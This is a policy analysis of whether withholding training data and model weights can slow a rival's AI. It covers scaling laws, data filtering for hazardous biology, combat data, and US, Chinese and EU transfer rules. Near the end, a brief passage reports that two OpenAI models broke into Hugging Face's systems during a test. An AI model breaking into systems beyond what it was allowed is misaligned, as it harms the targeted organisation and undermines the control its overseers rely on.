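Loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

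N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and endless data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for a small model, and the third is the penalty for a small dataset. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, the sum is:

1.69 + 0.074 + 0.094 = 1.858

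The next table keeps the model the same size and cuts the data.

| Training tokens | Loss, 2022 formula | Loss, corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 1.858 | 1.926 |
| 5 trillion | 1.878 | 1.936 |
| 1 trillion | 1.943 | 1.974 |

Under the 2022 formula, cutting the training data from 10 trillion tokens to 1 trillion lowers the probability that the model typically gives the correct next token from 15.6% to 14.3%. Developers spend enormous sums on improvements of this size.

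The corrected formula comes from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a replication that recovered 240 of the results from the colours of a published chart. It found that the DeepMind paper had rounded one exponent too far and that the DeepMind team's fitting software had stopped too early. The two formulas have different constants, so figures can be compared only within a column. With the corrected formula, a tenfold cut in data adds 0.048 to the loss, a little over half of the original estimate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main results hold under three ways of counting the models' parameters. But the example still extrapolates well beyond the evidence, because the models used to fit the formula were each trained on at most about 500 billion tokens.

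A developer can partly make up for missing data with a larger model. On the corrected formula, a developer with 5 trillion tokens needs about 1.6 times as many parameters to match the original model, and one with 1 trillion needs about 25 times as many. Training the model with 25 times as many parameters takes about 2.5 times as much compute as training the original, and generating each token takes 25 times as much arithmetic. On the 2022 formula, no model trained on 1 trillion tokens would be large enough, because a larger model can remove at most the 0.074 penalty for model size. A developer that loses data therefore needs more chips, which is a bigger problem if it is already short of them.

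The formula counts tokens regardless of their content, so a trillion tokens of advertising count the same as a trillion tokens of scientific papers. Loss is also an average over many kinds of text, so a model could be unable to answer any question about one specialised subject and still have almost as low a loss.

### How developers stretch a limited supply

Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by DeepSeek that developers with higher-quality data should use more of their compute for a larger model and less for training on extra tokens.

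A developer can also train on the same text more than once. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises a 2023 result that up to four passes through a dataset work almost as well as fresh text, after which the gains fall off quickly. By that rule, two passes through 5 trillion tokens would work almost as well as one pass through 10 trillion fresh ones. A developer with 1 trillion tokens would need ten passes to reach the same total, well beyond the four that work almost as well as fresh text.

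Kim and colleagues looked for ways to go further. They gave their models only 200 million tokens and as much compute as they liked. With ordinary methods, too many passes made the models worse, because they began to memorise the text instead of learning from it. The researchers found two remedies:

- *A stronger penalty on large weights.* The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one, and it discouraged memorising.
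- *Several models in place of one.* They trained models separately and averaged their predictions. Eight such models could then teach a single one, which kept 83% of the benefit.

The researchers estimate that, with these remedies, a developer needs about a fifth as much data to get the same result. In a separate test on mathematical text, their method did better with 4 billion tokens than ordinary training did with 73 billion.

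It isn't clear how well this would work at full size, since 10 trillion tokens is 50,000 times as much text as the main experiments used. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that the ideal recipe can require too many sequential training steps for any developer with a deadline. Its experiments also stop at 1.5 billion parameters and don't cover mixture-of-experts models, the design DeepSeek used for V3.

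Models can also write training text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on different mixtures of web pages and synthetic text. The best mixtures were about one third web pages rewritten by a model and two thirds original pages. At larger data budgets, models trained on these mixtures reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web pages alone. Training only on rewritten pages gave no such gain, and training on model-written textbooks gave worse results than training on ordinary web pages. Larger models also benefited less from synthetic text than smaller ones.

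The study found that a model with about 8 billion parameters rewrote pages as usefully as larger models did. Anyone can download a model of that size, so no government can keep this method for its own companies. But rewriting only improves text a developer already has and can't supply facts missing from the originals.

### Models trained with something left out

A few developers have deliberately removed training data, which is the closest thing to an experiment on data denial. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether leaving hazardous biology out of a language model's training data would keep the model ignorant of it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each.

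To find the relevant text, the researchers had a language model list keywords from 24,453 scientific documents. They searched the training data for documents containing at least two of the keywords. Their strictest filter deleted every match, which removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a shorter final stage. A milder version used a small classifier to check the matches in the final stage and deleted 5% of the documents there. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

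The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of the missing knowledge that didn't let them compare possible answers. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes answer by elimination. The researchers saw no decline in general knowledge or common sense. The gap in the models' knowledge also lasted through much more additional training than safeguards added to a finished model do, although nobody has shown that it would last indefinitely. The models could still use the missing information if someone put it in the prompt.

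These models were small by current standards, and the tests measured knowledge of related biology rather than the ability to cause harm. Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models weren't consistently harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a precise fact comes from a small set of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on precise knowledge. If they are right, withholding data could keep a model from learning particular facts but would do little to limit broad skills.

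The genome model Evo 2 gives similar evidence at a much larger scale. It predicts DNA as a language model predicts text. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe training the 40-billion-parameter model on 9.3 trillion DNA letters from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. They left out all viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals, plants and fungi. "We just wanted to be extra careful," said Brian Hie, one of the developers (Zimmer, 2026).

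Evo 2 predicts the effects of mutations in bacterial and human proteins about as well as the best specialised models. For proteins from human viruses, its predictions did not correlate with laboratory measurements, and when testers tried to get it to design such proteins, the results were effectively random. By contrast, Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) reports that a version specialised for bacteriophages (viruses that infect only bacteria) produced 16 working designs out of 285 tested.

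Training Evo 2 took about two thirds as much compute as training DeepSeek's V3. Neither that compute nor trillions of letters of other DNA made up for the missing data, so this kind of knowledge required the data itself.

Brixi and colleagues warn that later training for a specific task might get around the omission of data. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says that leaving data out tends to slow or deter people who want to misuse a model rather than stop them.

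These experiments do not show that a government could limit a rival's models in the same way, because O'Brien's team chose every document its models were trained on, and the models had no way to get more. A rival can search for other copies, pay for new measurements or steal what it needs. The viral genomes left out of Evo 2's training data, for example, were still in public databases. The rival has to succeed only once, because a filter works only if it catches nearly everything.

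The two kinds of withholding also have different aims. A safety-minded developer wants to leave a narrow gap in a model's abilities without harming the rest, and O'Brien's models lost roughly one in twelve training documents with no visible effect on their general ability. The same result would disappoint a government trying to slow a rival's AI industry, unless it cared about only one particular ability and controlled all the good sources of data for it.

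Missing data can still matter if replacing it is expensive or slow. The research collection that O'Brien's team used had cost over $200,000 to build, including its tests, even though the material was fairly harmless. Data on dangerous subjects would require rarer expertise, so a rival that could replace it in principle might still need a long time to do so.

### What combat data can teach

*Messier than Oil*, a 2020 CSET report by Husanjot Chahal, Ryan Fedasiuk and Carrick Flynn, concluded that the data China can draw from its 1.4 billion people and extensive surveillance probably doesn't give it an advantage in military AI. People who call data "the new oil" sometimes describe China as the new Saudi Arabia because it has so much of this data.

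According to the report summarized in *The Geopolitics of Data*, the total volume of raw data is a poor measure of a country's advantage, because each military application needs its own data. The advantage goes to the country that first gets the right data stored, cleaned, labelled and ready for training. Commercial data rarely helps with battlefield operations. The summary gives the example of a self-driving tank on shell-damaged ground, which would learn nothing useful from data on cars in city traffic. The report also notes that newer methods, such as learning from a few examples, might make large collections less important.

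Commercial data clearly carries over to military writing, translation and analysis. General language models learn mostly from civilian text, and the Chinese military now seeks them out for its own use, as its procurement notices for DeepSeek's models show. The argument that commercial data does not carry over holds up better for sensors and weapons, which have to recognise things that rarely appear on the internet.

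Brookings' *Why the AI revolution hasn't swept the military* points out that adversaries try to keep the US military from recording their sensors and equipment, or to make it record the wrong thing. An online shop's customers, by contrast, supply accurate data every time they buy something.

Even good recordings are of limited use until someone labels what they show. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at an event covered by AFCEA, a military communications association, that "the military IP [intellectual property] is the labeled data". Goldman and Grossman (2026) argue more broadly that militaries should compete to be best at the whole process of collecting data, building models from it and putting those models into military systems.

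Ukraine has gone further with this in wartime than anyone had when CSET wrote. Its Avengers AI Labs platform holds millions of images of tanks, artillery, infantry and drones from cameras and infrared sensors across the battlefield. According to the defence ministry, systems trained on this data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). The ministry has an interest in advertising the platform, and "help identify" is vague, but the number of feeds suggests the military uses the systems routinely.

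Ukraine shares this data by letting partners work inside its own systems:

- In January 2026 it launched the Dataroom, where Ukrainian defence companies can train and test their software, according to Gosselin-Malo (2026), in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*. Palantir is an American company that sells data-analysis software to armed forces. More than 100 companies had access by June, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* (2026), but the public announcements don't say who has which rights to the data.
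- In August it made Britain the first foreign partner with access to Avengers. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*, reports that up to 12 British companies can train on 5 million frames, and that the data never leaves the protected system.

The British arrangement resembles renting chips in a foreign data centre. It avoids much of the copy problem because Ukraine can cut off a partner at any time, and the partner has no files to keep. Partners presumably take the trained models out, since a drone has to carry one, and those models contain some of the information in the data.

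Raw footage is far more plentiful than prepared images. Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the American company Enabled Intelligence will train drone software on 500,000 hours of video from the war. The 5 million frames offered to British companies would make about 46 hours of video at 30 frames a second. The video archive is over 10,000 times as long, but much of it probably shows empty fields, so the smaller collection could still be more valuable.

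Russia would still have combat data if Ukraine's archive were withheld from it, because its own drones film the same front. China has less, since it hasn't fought a large war since 1979. It can record exercises and build simulations, but neither fully shows how foreign equipment looks and behaves under fire. Russia is the obvious supplier, and neither Ukraine nor the United States can stop it from sharing its recordings. These show Western tanks and drones in Ukrainian hands, which would probably interest Chinese planners more than Ukraine's pictures of Russian tanks.

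### Which data would be worth withholding?

General text isn't worth withholding from a rival that can copy it, train on it repeatedly or have a model rewrite it. Expert feedback and practice environments matter more to today's models, but a rival with money and skilled people can replace most of them. Robot data may add a lot to a system's ability, but China can collect plenty of its own.

Signals from radars, jammers and other military electronics are the best candidate. They are scarcer than battlefield video because the owner of a radar decides when to switch it on and can save some of its settings for wartime. A rival can't photograph those settings from a drone or find them online, and it would have trouble simulating equipment it has never observed. A model trained without examples of a signal may fail to recognise it. Labelled images of current weapons are the next best candidate,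 though their value falls as armies change their equipment and camouflage.

Unpublished results on dangerous pathogens also qualify. The Evo 2 experiment suggests that a model can't easily infer what was left out of its training data, and few laboratories can produce such results. Once the results are published, it is largely too late to withhold them. Arc Institute says that people have downloaded Evo 2's training dataset more than 48,000 times, and nobody could recall those copies if the developers turned out to have made a mistake in what they excluded.

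Process data from the most advanced chip factories also belongs on the list, because it could help a rival raise its yields and only a few companies can generate it.

All of this data is narrow in scope, so a Chinese developer without any of it could still train a good general language model if it had the chips.

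## Which data may not cross borders today, and why?

Governments stop some data from leaving their countries, mostly to keep spies from buying personal records, to protect privacy or to guard the know-how behind weapons. Any effect on AI is usually a by-product, and no major government yet restricts training data as such to slow a rival's AI.

The Data Security Program, which took effect on 8 April 2025, is the American rule most like an export control on data. The Department of Justice's *Data Security* describes it as setting up "what are effectively export controls" on sensitive data about Americans.

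### What the Data Security Program forbids

The program limits business deals that would give certain foreign governments, or people and companies tied to them, access to large collections of Americans' personal data. The eCFR's *Determination of Countries of Concern* lists six countries: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The program also covers foreign companies that are based in those countries or at least half owned by parties there, along with those companies' employees abroad. A Chinese citizen living in the United States normally counts as a US person.

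The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) sets a different threshold for each kind of data:

| Data about Americans | The program applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other large-scale molecular data, such as a survey of a person's proteins | 1,000 people |
| Fingerprints, face scans and other biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
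| Location to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 devices |
| Health records | 10,000 people |
| Financial records | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a passport number | 100,000 people |

The count adds up all deals between the same two parties over 12 months, so a broker can't avoid the threshold by splitting a large sale into smaller ones. If a dataset mixes several kinds of data, the lowest threshold applies. No minimum applies to location data from listed government and military sites, or to records that a seller markets as belonging to government staff.

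The restrictions also cover anonymized and encrypted data. *Closing the Front Door* (Licata, 2026) explains why by citing a New York Times investigation of 50 billion supposedly anonymous location records from 12 million Americans. The reporters tracked a Secret Service agent's phone and worked out where the president had been.

The program bans some deals and allows others under certain conditions. An American company may not sell or license the data to a covered buyer, or make any covered deal that gives access to bulk genomic data or to the blood and tissue it comes from. The company may hire staff or contractors in a country of concern, or take investment from there, if it follows federal security requirements that limit their access to the data. A company that sells data to a buyer elsewhere, such as a European advertising exchange, must have the buyer promise not to resell it to a country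 of concern.

These restrictions apply only to commercial deals. In one of the Justice Department's examples, an American researcher shares bulk genomic data with a co-author in a country of concern, and the program doesn't apply because nobody pays anyone. If a university in that country gave the American a grant in return for the data, the transfer would be illegal. Under ordinary export controls, by contrast, a controlled file needs a licence even if the owner gives it away.

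### Is the aim to stop spying or to slow AI?

The White House's *Executive Order 14117* (2024), which ordered the program, gives both reasons. It warns that countries of concern could use bulk data to "fuel the creation and refinement of AI". It treats this as dangerous because better AI would help them exploit the data, for example by finding patterns across unrelated datasets that reveal who works for the US government. The order therefore presents AI mainly as a tool for espionage. The Justice Department's later summary also lists the development of "AI and military capabilities" as a danger in its own right.

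The thresholds fit espionage much better than AI training. A hundred human genomes contain about 300 billion DNA letters, or 3% of what the Evo 2 genome model trained on. Any two people's genomes are about 99.9% alike, so a model would learn little from the repetition. Location data is useful to a spy in even smaller amounts. The Justice Department cites WIRED reporters who bought advertising data and tracked up to 189 devices inside a German air base that reportedly stores American nuclear weapons. The reporters could map the base's entrances and follow people home.

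Two of the department's examples deal directly with AI training. In the first, an American company collects the locations of self-driving cars and sells them to its parent company in a country of concern. The sale is illegal whether the parent wants the data to develop AI, as in the example, or for marketing.

In the second, the American subsidiary of a foreign company trains a chatbot on Americans' health records and sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent. This is illegal if the subsidiary knows, or should know, that users can get the chatbot to reproduce the records. The department adds that licensing the chatbot does not necessarily give access to the data. By that reasoning, the subsidiary could license to its parent a chatbot that had learned just as much medicine from the records but couldn't reveal them. The program mostly doesn't restrict the abilities a model gains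 from the records.

Most training data falls outside the program because the rules exclude data that doesn't relate to an individual or is already lawfully public. The program therefore largely doesn't cover web text, computer code, factory measurements or battlefield video. The emergency-powers law behind it also bars the president from restricting "informational materials" such as books and films, though the Justice Department does not extend that protection to a dataset that a seller builds to a customer's specifications.

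The program also doesn't cover the expert demonstrations and practice environments that developers now buy. American firms such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor produce this material. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) objects that American companies sell such data to Chinese laboratories under a policy that amounts to "no rule at all". Dagher is campaigning for a new restriction, but the text of the program supports him on this point. An expert's worked solution to a programming problem contains no sensitive personal data, so the program's thresholds don't apply to it.

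### Enforcement so far

By May 2026 the only amendment the Justice Department listed was an April 2025 correction to a cross-reference. Licata, who helped run the office that built the program and has an obvious interest in its survival, wrote in August 2026 that it had "largely remained inert" since the department published guidance in April 2025. The department had yet to bring its first civil case. It had estimated that running the program would take about $15 million a year, but the administration's public budget request for 2027 included no money for the program.

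The trade in personal data seems to continue. In 2023 researchers at Duke University bought records on nearly 30,000 American service members for 12 to 32 cents each. For 2025, when the program was in force for most of the year, 33 data brokers told California that they had sold data to, or shared it with, buyers tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Some of those transfers may have been too small to be illegal. In April 2026 the US military command for the Middle East confirmed reports that adversaries were using commercial location data to target or watch its personnel.

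The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024 overlaps with the program. It bars data brokers from passing sensitive data that identifies Americans to those same four countries, or to companies they control. The law has no minimum quantity, so it applies even to a single person's record. But it covers only brokers that resell data they did not collect themselves, whereas the Data Security Program also covers the app or hospital that collected the data.

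The FTC, the consumer-protection agency that enforces the Act, sent warning letters to 13 brokers in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Cautions Data Brokers Against Sharing With China, Russia* (2026) reports that the brokers offered products that revealed who served in the armed forces. A warning letter carries no penalty, but a broker that has received one will find it harder to claim ignorance later.

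### Biomedical data

Since 4 April 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, has refused institutions in the six countries access to its controlled repositories, where approved researchers can study genomes alongside medical histories. This goes further than the Justice Department's restrictions in that it also covers unpaid access, which closes part of the gap for unpaid collaboration.

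According to Health Law Advisor's *DOJ's Final Rule on Bulk Data Transfers*, NIH extended its restrictions to human samples in a policy change of 24 September 2025, which bars researchers it funds from sending them to institutions in countries of concern, directly or through others. Without this restriction, a foreign laboratory could sequence the samples and produce the data itself.

These rules could hold back some medical AI, because records that link genes to illness over many years are slow to replace. China can build such collections from its own much larger population, though they would represent other populations less well. The rules do little about biological weapons, because the Data Security Program excludes pathogen data, even when it is part of a human dataset.

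### Technical information and the exemption for published work

Ordinary export law controls information according to what it helps someone make. The State Department controls technical data on weapons, such as the design of a missile's guidance system. The Commerce Department controls "technology", which means information that someone needs to develop, produce or use a listed item. An unpublished recipe for making an advanced chip can therefore need an export licence, just as chipmaking machines do. Governments also classify many of their military recordings, which makes sharing them a crime wherever the recipient is.

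Unclassified technology is generally exempt from the Commerce Department's rules once an article, a book or a public website makes it available to anyone without restrictions. University research that scientists intend to publish is usually exempt as well. Requiring a licence for information that anyone can already read would achieve very little, and in the United States it would also raise free-speech problems under the Constitution. The exceptions are narrow. For instance, the department still controls files that a 3D printer or milling machine can use to make a gun, even if someone has posted them online.

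This exemption lifts export controls on nearly all the text that language models train on. It also lets a company lift the controls on its own unclassified technology by publishing it.

BIS has tried at least once to control software for a particular kind of AI training. In January 2020, it began requiring a licence to send certain software for analysing satellite images anywhere except Canada. The software had to be specially designed to train a neural network on such images, and it had to do four things:

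1. Let the user pick out examples of an object, such as a vehicle, through a graphical interface.
2. Adjust the examples to a common scale, colour and rotation.
3. Train the network to detect the object.
4. Use the trained network to find the object in other images by matching its rotational pattern.

The control covered only programs with all of these features, so a developer could avoid it by leaving out the graphical interface, much as Nvidia avoided the 2022 chip rule by slowing the A100's links. The control also did not cover the satellite images, the labels or general software for training neural networks.

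BIS had put the software in a temporary category meant to give the agency time to win other countries' agreement. It renewed the control twice, extending it to January 2023, and doesn't seem to have replaced it with a permanent one. The control was so narrow that few exporters would have noticed it, so it is poor evidence about whether restricting AI software can work.

### China's rules on data and algorithms

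China restricts data transfers to every foreign country. Its 2021 Data Security Law protects "important data", which could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked or misused. Regulators set the detailed definition for each industry. A company must pass a government security review before sending such data abroad.

Separate thresholds apply to personal data. Under rules from March 2024, most companies need the security review to export data on more than a million people in a year, or sensitive data on more than 10,000. Smaller transfers generally require a standard contract or a certificate, but companies can export ordinary data on fewer than 100,000 people without either. Many everyday transfers, such as those for hotel bookings, are exempt.

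The effect on AI is clearest in self-driving cars. Since 2021, carmakers in China have had to treat video from outside the car as "important data" if it shows faces or number plates. Elon Musk told investors in January 2025 that China would not let Tesla take its training video out of the country, while the US government would not let Tesla train in China. Tesla had turned to videos of Chinese streets freely available online. The rule evidently deprived Tesla of its best data, though the public video was a partial substitute.

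China also keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. In August 2020, weeks after President Trump ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app TikTok, Beijing added technology that uses personal data to recommend content. TikTok's main asset is an algorithm of that kind, so ByteDance then needed the Chinese government's consent to sell the algorithm.

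That gave Beijing a say in how an American law was carried out. In 2024 Congress required ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but the Trump administration repeatedly delayed enforcement while negotiating with Beijing. The deal that closed in January 2026 gave investors led by Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX control of a new American company, and left ByteDance with just under 20%. ByteDance licensed the algorithm instead of selling it, and the new company is to retrain it on American users' data.

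China's control worked because ByteDance alone owned the algorithm, had not published it, and does most of its business under Chinese law. A government has much less leverage over technology held by several companies in different countries.

Beijing now wants to extend the catalogue. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that on 16 October it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would apply to a Chinese company that installs overseas a model containing restricted technology, but not to foreign customers who use the model online. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) adds that the full draft has 40 entries, and that since the day of the announcement companies have had to register some transfers in advance.

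Unlike the US Data Security Program, this draft targets AI capability. However, it covers technology rather than training data, and it exempts online access, so Chinese companies can keep selling their models' outputs to foreign customers while the models stay in China.

### Privacy rules and free-flow agreements

The European Union restricts transfers of personal data to protect the people it describes. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company may send personal data outside the European Economic Area if the European Commission has found that the destination protects such data adequately. The Commission has found this for Japan and for American companies that join a certification scheme. Otherwise, the company usually has to sign a standard contract and check that the destination's laws won't undermine the contract's protections. These rules apply to any amount of personal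 data.

The EU's limits on sending personal data abroad also cover remote access. In May 2025, Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could view European users' data and TikTok had not shown that the data was as safe there as in Europe. TikTok said it would appeal.

The American program covers truly anonymous data and the European rules do not, because their aims differ. Anonymous records that do the individual no harm may still show an enemy where soldiers gather. The two treat AI models more alike. The EU's data-protection board concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, because someone may be able to extract the data from it. The Justice Department applied similar reasoning in its chatbot example.

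For many years the United States tried to stop other governments from restricting data. The Atlantic Council traces this to a belief that the internet should stay free and open. The 2020 trade agreement with Canada and Mexico bars the three governments from blocking data transfers that businesses need, with exceptions for legitimate public policy and essential security. A 2019 agreement with Japan has a similar rule.

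In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for rules guaranteeing free data flows in talks at the World Trade Organization, saying it needed room to regulate technology companies at home. According to Lawfare, national security was also part of the reason. The text negotiators published in July 2024 had no general guarantee of free data flows, and the United States did not endorse it.

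The US government has since resumed seeking open data flows in deals with individual countries. In a July 2025 joint statement, for example, Indonesia agreed to make it easier to transfer personal data to the United States. rebuilding.tech's *Securing Access to Foreign Data Flows for AI* proposes that the president direct negotiators to seek terms that protect the sharing of data for training American models. A government that asks for other countries' training data will find it harder to justify withholding its own, except from a short list of adversaries. The 2024 executive order limited its restrictions to such a list and ruled out any general requirement to store Americans' data in the United States.

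| Regime | Purpose | What it covers | Effect on AI capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Data Security Program | Prevent espionage and blackmail | Commercial access to bulk personal data from six countries | Small for general models, larger for medical ones |
| US data-broker law of 2024 | The same | Brokers' sales to four countries | Very small |
| NIH limits | Protect patients' data and samples | Controlled repositories and human samples | Could slow some medical AI |
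| US controls on technical information | Protect know-how for weapons and other sensitive goods | Unpublished technical information | Protects some data that is hard to replace |
| US satellite-image control, 2020 | Protect a military advantage | One narrow type of training software | Probably none |
| Chinese data rules | National security and state control | Important data and large transfers of personal data | Clear for foreign makers of self-driving cars |
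| Chinese export catalogue | Keep key technology at home | Recommendation algorithms, and 23 AI technologies if the draft passes | Small so far, possibly larger under the draft |
| EU transfer rules | Privacy | Personal data in any quantity | Adds cost and delay |
| Free-flow trade agreements | Commerce | Business data moving between members | Makes foreign training data easier to get |

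## Can a trained model's weights be stopped at a border?

A model's weights are a file produced using the developer's data, chips and research, so anyone who copies it avoids the whole cost of training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, a research organisation that often advises the US government, gives this as a reason to guard the weights above all else. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

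Sending the result abroad takes minutes. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit link carries 10 billion bits a second:

8 trillion ÷ 10 billion = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

If the sender encrypts the file, a border agency can't tell it from any other large file.

Whoever receives the file still needs the model's architecture and enough compute to run it. The architecture is the design that determines how the numbers fit together, though RAND notes that an engineer might work this out from the weights. As for compute, one server with eight H200s has just enough memory for a 1-terabyte model. At the end of October, such a server cost about 6 million yuan (roughly $850,000) in mainland China, or about 1% of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train.

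Running the model at scale is much more expensive. RAND's 2024 estimate was just under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, 10,000 agents writing 35 tokens a second each would cost about $150,000 a day, or $55 million a year. A country that copied an American model would therefore need a large data centre to get the full benefit and even more chips to train a successor, and chip controls limit its ability to do either.

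### The control of January 2025

The United States has only once created an export control specifically for model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, added export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091 to the Commerce Control List. This entry covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. That is about 30 times the compute DeepSeek used to train V3, and it would take 10,000 H100s about 292 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed.

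Sending such weights to any other country required a licence. BIS would deny applications by default, except for exports to 18 close partners such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Companies headquartered in the United States or one of those partners could generally receive weights without a licence, and could also store them in most other countries if the site met certain security conditions.

The control extended to models trained abroad. BIS treated a foreign data centre as a factory and the American-controlled chips inside as a "major component" of it, so weights trained on Nvidia chips in Abu Dhabi came under US law. But BIS put no new limits on using a model over the internet, which matched its long-held view of software. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that, under this view, a company exports software if it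 lets people abroad download it, but not if it only lets them use it on an American server.

BIS also warned cloud companies about customers from outside the partner countries. Suppose the American subsidiary of an Indian company rented a US cluster to train a model above the threshold. The subsidiary would receive the weights when training ended and could send them to its parent within minutes. BIS told cloud providers to ask such customers whether they planned to export the model and, if so, to apply for a licence or tell the customer that it had to apply for one. A provider that ignored the warning risked aiding and abetting a violation.

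BIS exempted several kinds of model:

- Models whose weights the developer had published.
- Unpublished models weaker than the best published one, because nobody would bother to steal them.
- Published models that someone had trained further, as long as the extra training took no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the original training, whichever was higher. BIS called this a relatively small amount, but it is about six times what DeepSeek used to train V3 from scratch.

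A developer that wanted to send its model to one bank in Brazil needed a licence, which BIS would probably refuse. Because published weights were exempt, the same developer could post the model's weights online for everyone, including the Chinese army, without a licence.

### Why BIS adopted the control and then repealed it

BIS argued that a single leak could do permanent damage, because a terrorist group that obtained an advanced model's weights could keep using the model indefinitely and could more easily remove the safeguards that stop it from helping with weapons. BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations because models below that level were already available from foreign sources. It admitted that the number of operations was only a proxy for what a model could do and said it would consider better measures.

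BIS exempted published weights because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks "for now". Small companies used them to build products such as translation tools, and independent researchers used them to study safety. BIS also knew of no published model above the threshold.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. BIS dropped the rule 48 hours before the deadline, citing "burdensome" requirements, according to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and trade risks. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, quotes the Commerce Department calling the policies behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Commerce said dropping the rule would help the United States stay at the forefront of AI.

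GAO found that the rule nonetheless remained legally in effect, and that the promise not to enforce it was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. American developers therefore had a legal duty for 18 months that officials had said they would not enforce. The Bureau of Industry and Security repealed the rule on 19 November 2026, and Morrison Foerster lists ECCN 4E091 among the parts removed.

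The reasons Commerce gave in May 2025 were about the whole scheme, which mostly affected chip exporters. They don't address the argument that a leaked model can't be recalled.

Some narrower limits on weights don't depend on ECCN 4E091. The January 2026 policy on H200s includes a condition that limits who may receive models trained on the licensed chips. General export law probably requires a licence to give unpublished American weights to most companies on the Entity List. But there is no longer a general rule against sending a frontier model's weights to an ordinary company abroad.

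### What is left to withhold when China publishes its models?

The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, so American export controls can't keep that level of ability from anyone. At most, they can protect the lead that the best private model has over the best open-weight one, which was four to seven months in 2026 tests of cyber skills.

If BIS had kept ECCN 4E091, Chinese developers would in effect have decided how much it covered, because each time one of them published a stronger model, every American model below that level would have become exempt. This exemption was sensible, since it would have kept BIS from restricting abilities that anyone could download, though it also meant the control would have protected less and less if Chinese developers had kept catching up. But if Beijing's draft export catalogue led Chinese companies to publish less, an American control would have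 more to protect.

The main argument for restricting publication of a model's weights is that it can't be undone. A company that finds a dangerous ability in a model it hosts can add safeguards or shut the model down, but it can't do either to copies on other people's machines. Publication also gives foreign armies models that they may lack the chips to train. The Chinese military's interest in DeepSeek's models suggests that armies want them.

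Opponents point to how people use open models. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to investigate and contain the breach, according to International Business Times' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026). A defender can run such a model on its own machines, without sending sensitive records to another company. This is only one incident, but it is an example of the defensive use that BIS had in mind when it exempted published weights.

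A ban on publishing weights could also fail in court. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the US Constitution protects encryption source code as speech. The argument is weaker for weights because people don't write or read them, but a company would have good reason to sue.

Whether a restriction makes sense depends on how far the model is ahead of those already public. If an American company publishes a model weaker than Moonshot's Kimi K3, China gains little that it doesn't already have, and a ban would mostly push foreign developers towards Chinese models. If the model is well ahead of everything public and can carry out serious cyberattacks, the case for a restriction is much stronger. The leading American companies already keep their best models private for commercial reasons, so a rule limited to such models would affect them little today, but it would matter if one of them decided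 to publish its best model.

The US government has also been considering limits on models entering the country. In August, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* that the United States was weighing a ban on open-weight AI. The Chinese government has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale (2026) in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. A ban on using Chinese models might protect American users from hidden flaws or help American companies sell their own models, but it would not keep anything from China.

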